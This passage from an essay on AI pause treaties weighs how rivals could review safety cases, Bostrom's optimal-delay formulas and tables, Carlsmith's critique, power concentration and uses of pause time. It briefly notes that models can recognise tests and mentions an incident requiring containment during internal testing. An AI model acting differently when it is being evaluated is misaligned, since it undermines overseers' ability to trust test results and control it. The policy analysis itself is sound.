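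Reviewing a safety case is much harder between rivals because there is no neutral party to do it. The safety case may reveal how the company trained its system. If some of the reviewers were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, Washington would assume that Beijing had learned the method. Any secret Chinese project could then use it on whatever chips inspectors had missed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a leaked method that halved that need would save such a project nearly five months.

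Carlsmith considers several ways round this, though none satisfies him:

- The rivals share their methods freely. The leader would lose less by this if spies were going to steal them anyway, but it would still give up its lead in algorithms, and security officials would hate the idea.
- Nobody approves anything and everyone simply stops. No secrets leak, but developers can't use what safety researchers learn, and governments may be less willing to sign.
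- One coalition imposes limits on its rivals and approves only its own systems. This avoids sharing secrets but gives the coalition enormous power.
- More neutral evaluators, or AI systems that help with the checking, review the evidence without passing on the secrets.

How much confidential information a reviewer needs depends on the condition for lifting the ceiling. Testers who try to provoke harmful output need only to use the system, so a company could let a rival's experts take part without showing them how it trained the model. But those experts would have to look inside the system to confirm a complete account of its internal concepts. Because models can recognise tests, the results of such testing are the easiest evidence to share but the least reassuring about loss of control.

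### The case for short delays

While developers wait for approval, people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay is justified despite these deaths, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Doing nothing is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

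His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

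The result changes when waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk from AI starts at p and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if that comes out negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

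| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall is proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. Most justified delays are short, either because waiting achieves too little or because it achieves enough quickly. But a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting more than nine years, so the common summary that only short delays are justified is too simple. The justified delay also depends on how people value the future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the same risk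 again justifies no delay.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up when researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, safety improves slowly for five years before the system exists, rapidly for about 16 months afterwards, and then slowly again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after the system exists is about 1.3 years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely. He also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause when it would help.

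On this view, Plan A's late pause is better timed than MIRI's early ceiling. But in the model, a finished system is harmless until someone launches it. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests, so a late pause requires developers to contain the system they are studying.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from launching on a fixed date to launching sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. This favours lifting a ceiling when set conditions are met rather than after a fixed term, provided that the people in charge act on the test results.

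In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. But adding up years of life has disturbing results even when only people now alive are counted. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would be worthwhile if the survivors could expect 1,400 years of life each.

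### How much does a year of waiting cost?

Carlsmith accepts Bostrom's way of reasoning but thinks it supports longer delays. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, a death rate of 0.75%, which is less than a third of the rate Bostrom uses. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

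The choice of death rate matters a great deal. Take an AI risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, and put each background rate into Bostrom's formula:

| What waiting exposes people to | Yearly risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Individual death, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Individual death, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| Other existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 29 years |

Carlsmith's rate is better for a short delay because it is the share of people who die in a year. Bostrom's rate spreads deaths evenly over the next few decades, although most will come later, when people now alive are old. The yearly rate for this group will rise as they age, but even if it reached 1%, the best delay would be nearly nine years, far more than eight months.

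The 29-year wait in the last row is not a realistic plan, because safety research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for that long, and no ceiling is likely to last that long. The background dangers could also change during the wait. AI below the ceiling might help terrorists make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous, or it might improve medicine and defences against pandemics, which would make waiting safer.

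The same reasoning counts against waiting for certainty. Once the risk from AI has fallen to 1%, cutting it by a tenth over another year removes only 0.1 percentage points, no more than the risk from other existential dangers in that year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Carlsmith therefore criticises conditions that require formal proof or overwhelming consensus, and the first of MIRI's conditions comes close to that. A government could reply that it needs a large margin for error because nobody can measure the risk to within a few percentage points, let alone a tenth of one. That is a reasonable argument for a strict standard, but not for one that researchers could never meet.

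### Power, rivals and the end of the limits

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Governments could misuse intrusive inspections, and the difficulty of approving systems across borders pushes governments towards a single project or a single dominant country. Bostrom adds that a worldwide ban could become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. A national ban that exempted the armed forces could move AI from companies to the military.

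Carlsmith replies that uncontrolled development also concentrates power, in whichever company or government gets ahead, and that a slowdown gives other institutions time to prepare. A treaty could divide authority among several independent bodies, require them to publish their decisions and make their powers expire. Expiry is a point in favour of Finke's fixed term, despite the term's low grade for accuracy. But the reply is weaker than the equivalent one about safety research, because a government can use a pause to increase its control, while technical knowledge rarely shrinks during one.

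Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states, either because a rival catches up during the pause or because it learns secrets when reviewers approve new systems. Carlsmith criticises people concerned about AI safety for being too reluctant to admit this drawback. One reply is to freeze everyone in place, but China has good reasons to refuse that. Another is to keep the pause short and mutual. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were close, both governments could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. Neither would then give up much of a lead, but this helps less if the pause is longer or one side starts further ahead.

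A third danger is that developers could make an enormous leap when the limits end, because chips and algorithms may keep improving under a ceiling that applies only to training runs. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example of an agreement, there would be about a thousand times as much after five years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the combined gain would be about 250,000-fold. The real figure would probably be lower, because fewer people would buy chips they couldn't use for training, but the leap could still be far larger than anything safety researchers had prepared for.

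The best protection is to avoid a single end date, as both Finke and Carlsmith propose. If the members raised the ceiling tenfold at a time, they could study each generation of systems before allowing the next. They could also limit chip production while the ceiling is in place. But gradual steps work only while the agreement holds. If it collapsed, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once.

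### What to do with the time

How long a ceiling should last depends on what people would do while it was in place. Carlsmith compares research by humans, research by AI and attempts to make humans more intelligent.

| Use of the time | What takes the time | What the ceiling has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment research | Researchers are few and slow | Models worth studying |
| Automated alignment research | People must make sure that the AI researchers are safe | Capable models, and enough chips to run many of them |
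| Biological enhancement | Both the biology and the enhanced researchers are slow | Little AI, unless it helps with the biology |
| Copying human brains into software | Laboratory experiments are slow | Chips to run the copies, and probably AI to help create them |

Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, which is probably longer than governments would sustain a ceiling. Finke's agreement would last at most seven years, and the one in Gan's main example would last about 19 months. AI could speed up the early biology, but the enhanced people would still think at a biological pace, and there would be few of them.

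Software copies of human brains would avoid that problem, because they could run fast and in large numbers. If the copies were accurate enough, they would also have human motives, which might make them easier to trust than an AI. A large effort with help from AI could speed their development, but Carlsmith expects safe automated researchers to arrive sooner. Partial success might also help if researchers used what they learned about brains to make AI think more like people.

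Human researchers could make good use of even a short ceiling if the remaining problems were modest, as in the invented example with a ten-point gap. If alignment is much harder, they would need much more time, which is why Carlsmith puts most of his hope in automated research.

Some of that research could continue even under MIRI's very low ceiling. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each half-hour training run in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. But researchers couldn't test whether the repairs carry over to stronger models without having those models, so the ceiling would have to rise before they could collect the most important evidence for raising it further. A small, closely monitored exemption for safety experiments could let them collect some of that evidence before the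 general ceiling rises.

Governments could also use the time to prepare for job losses, improve inspections, or decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and that no ceiling would hold well enough to make that a real option. If he is right that any ceiling will eventually fail, the safety research has to finish before then, whatever conditions the treaty sets for lifting it.
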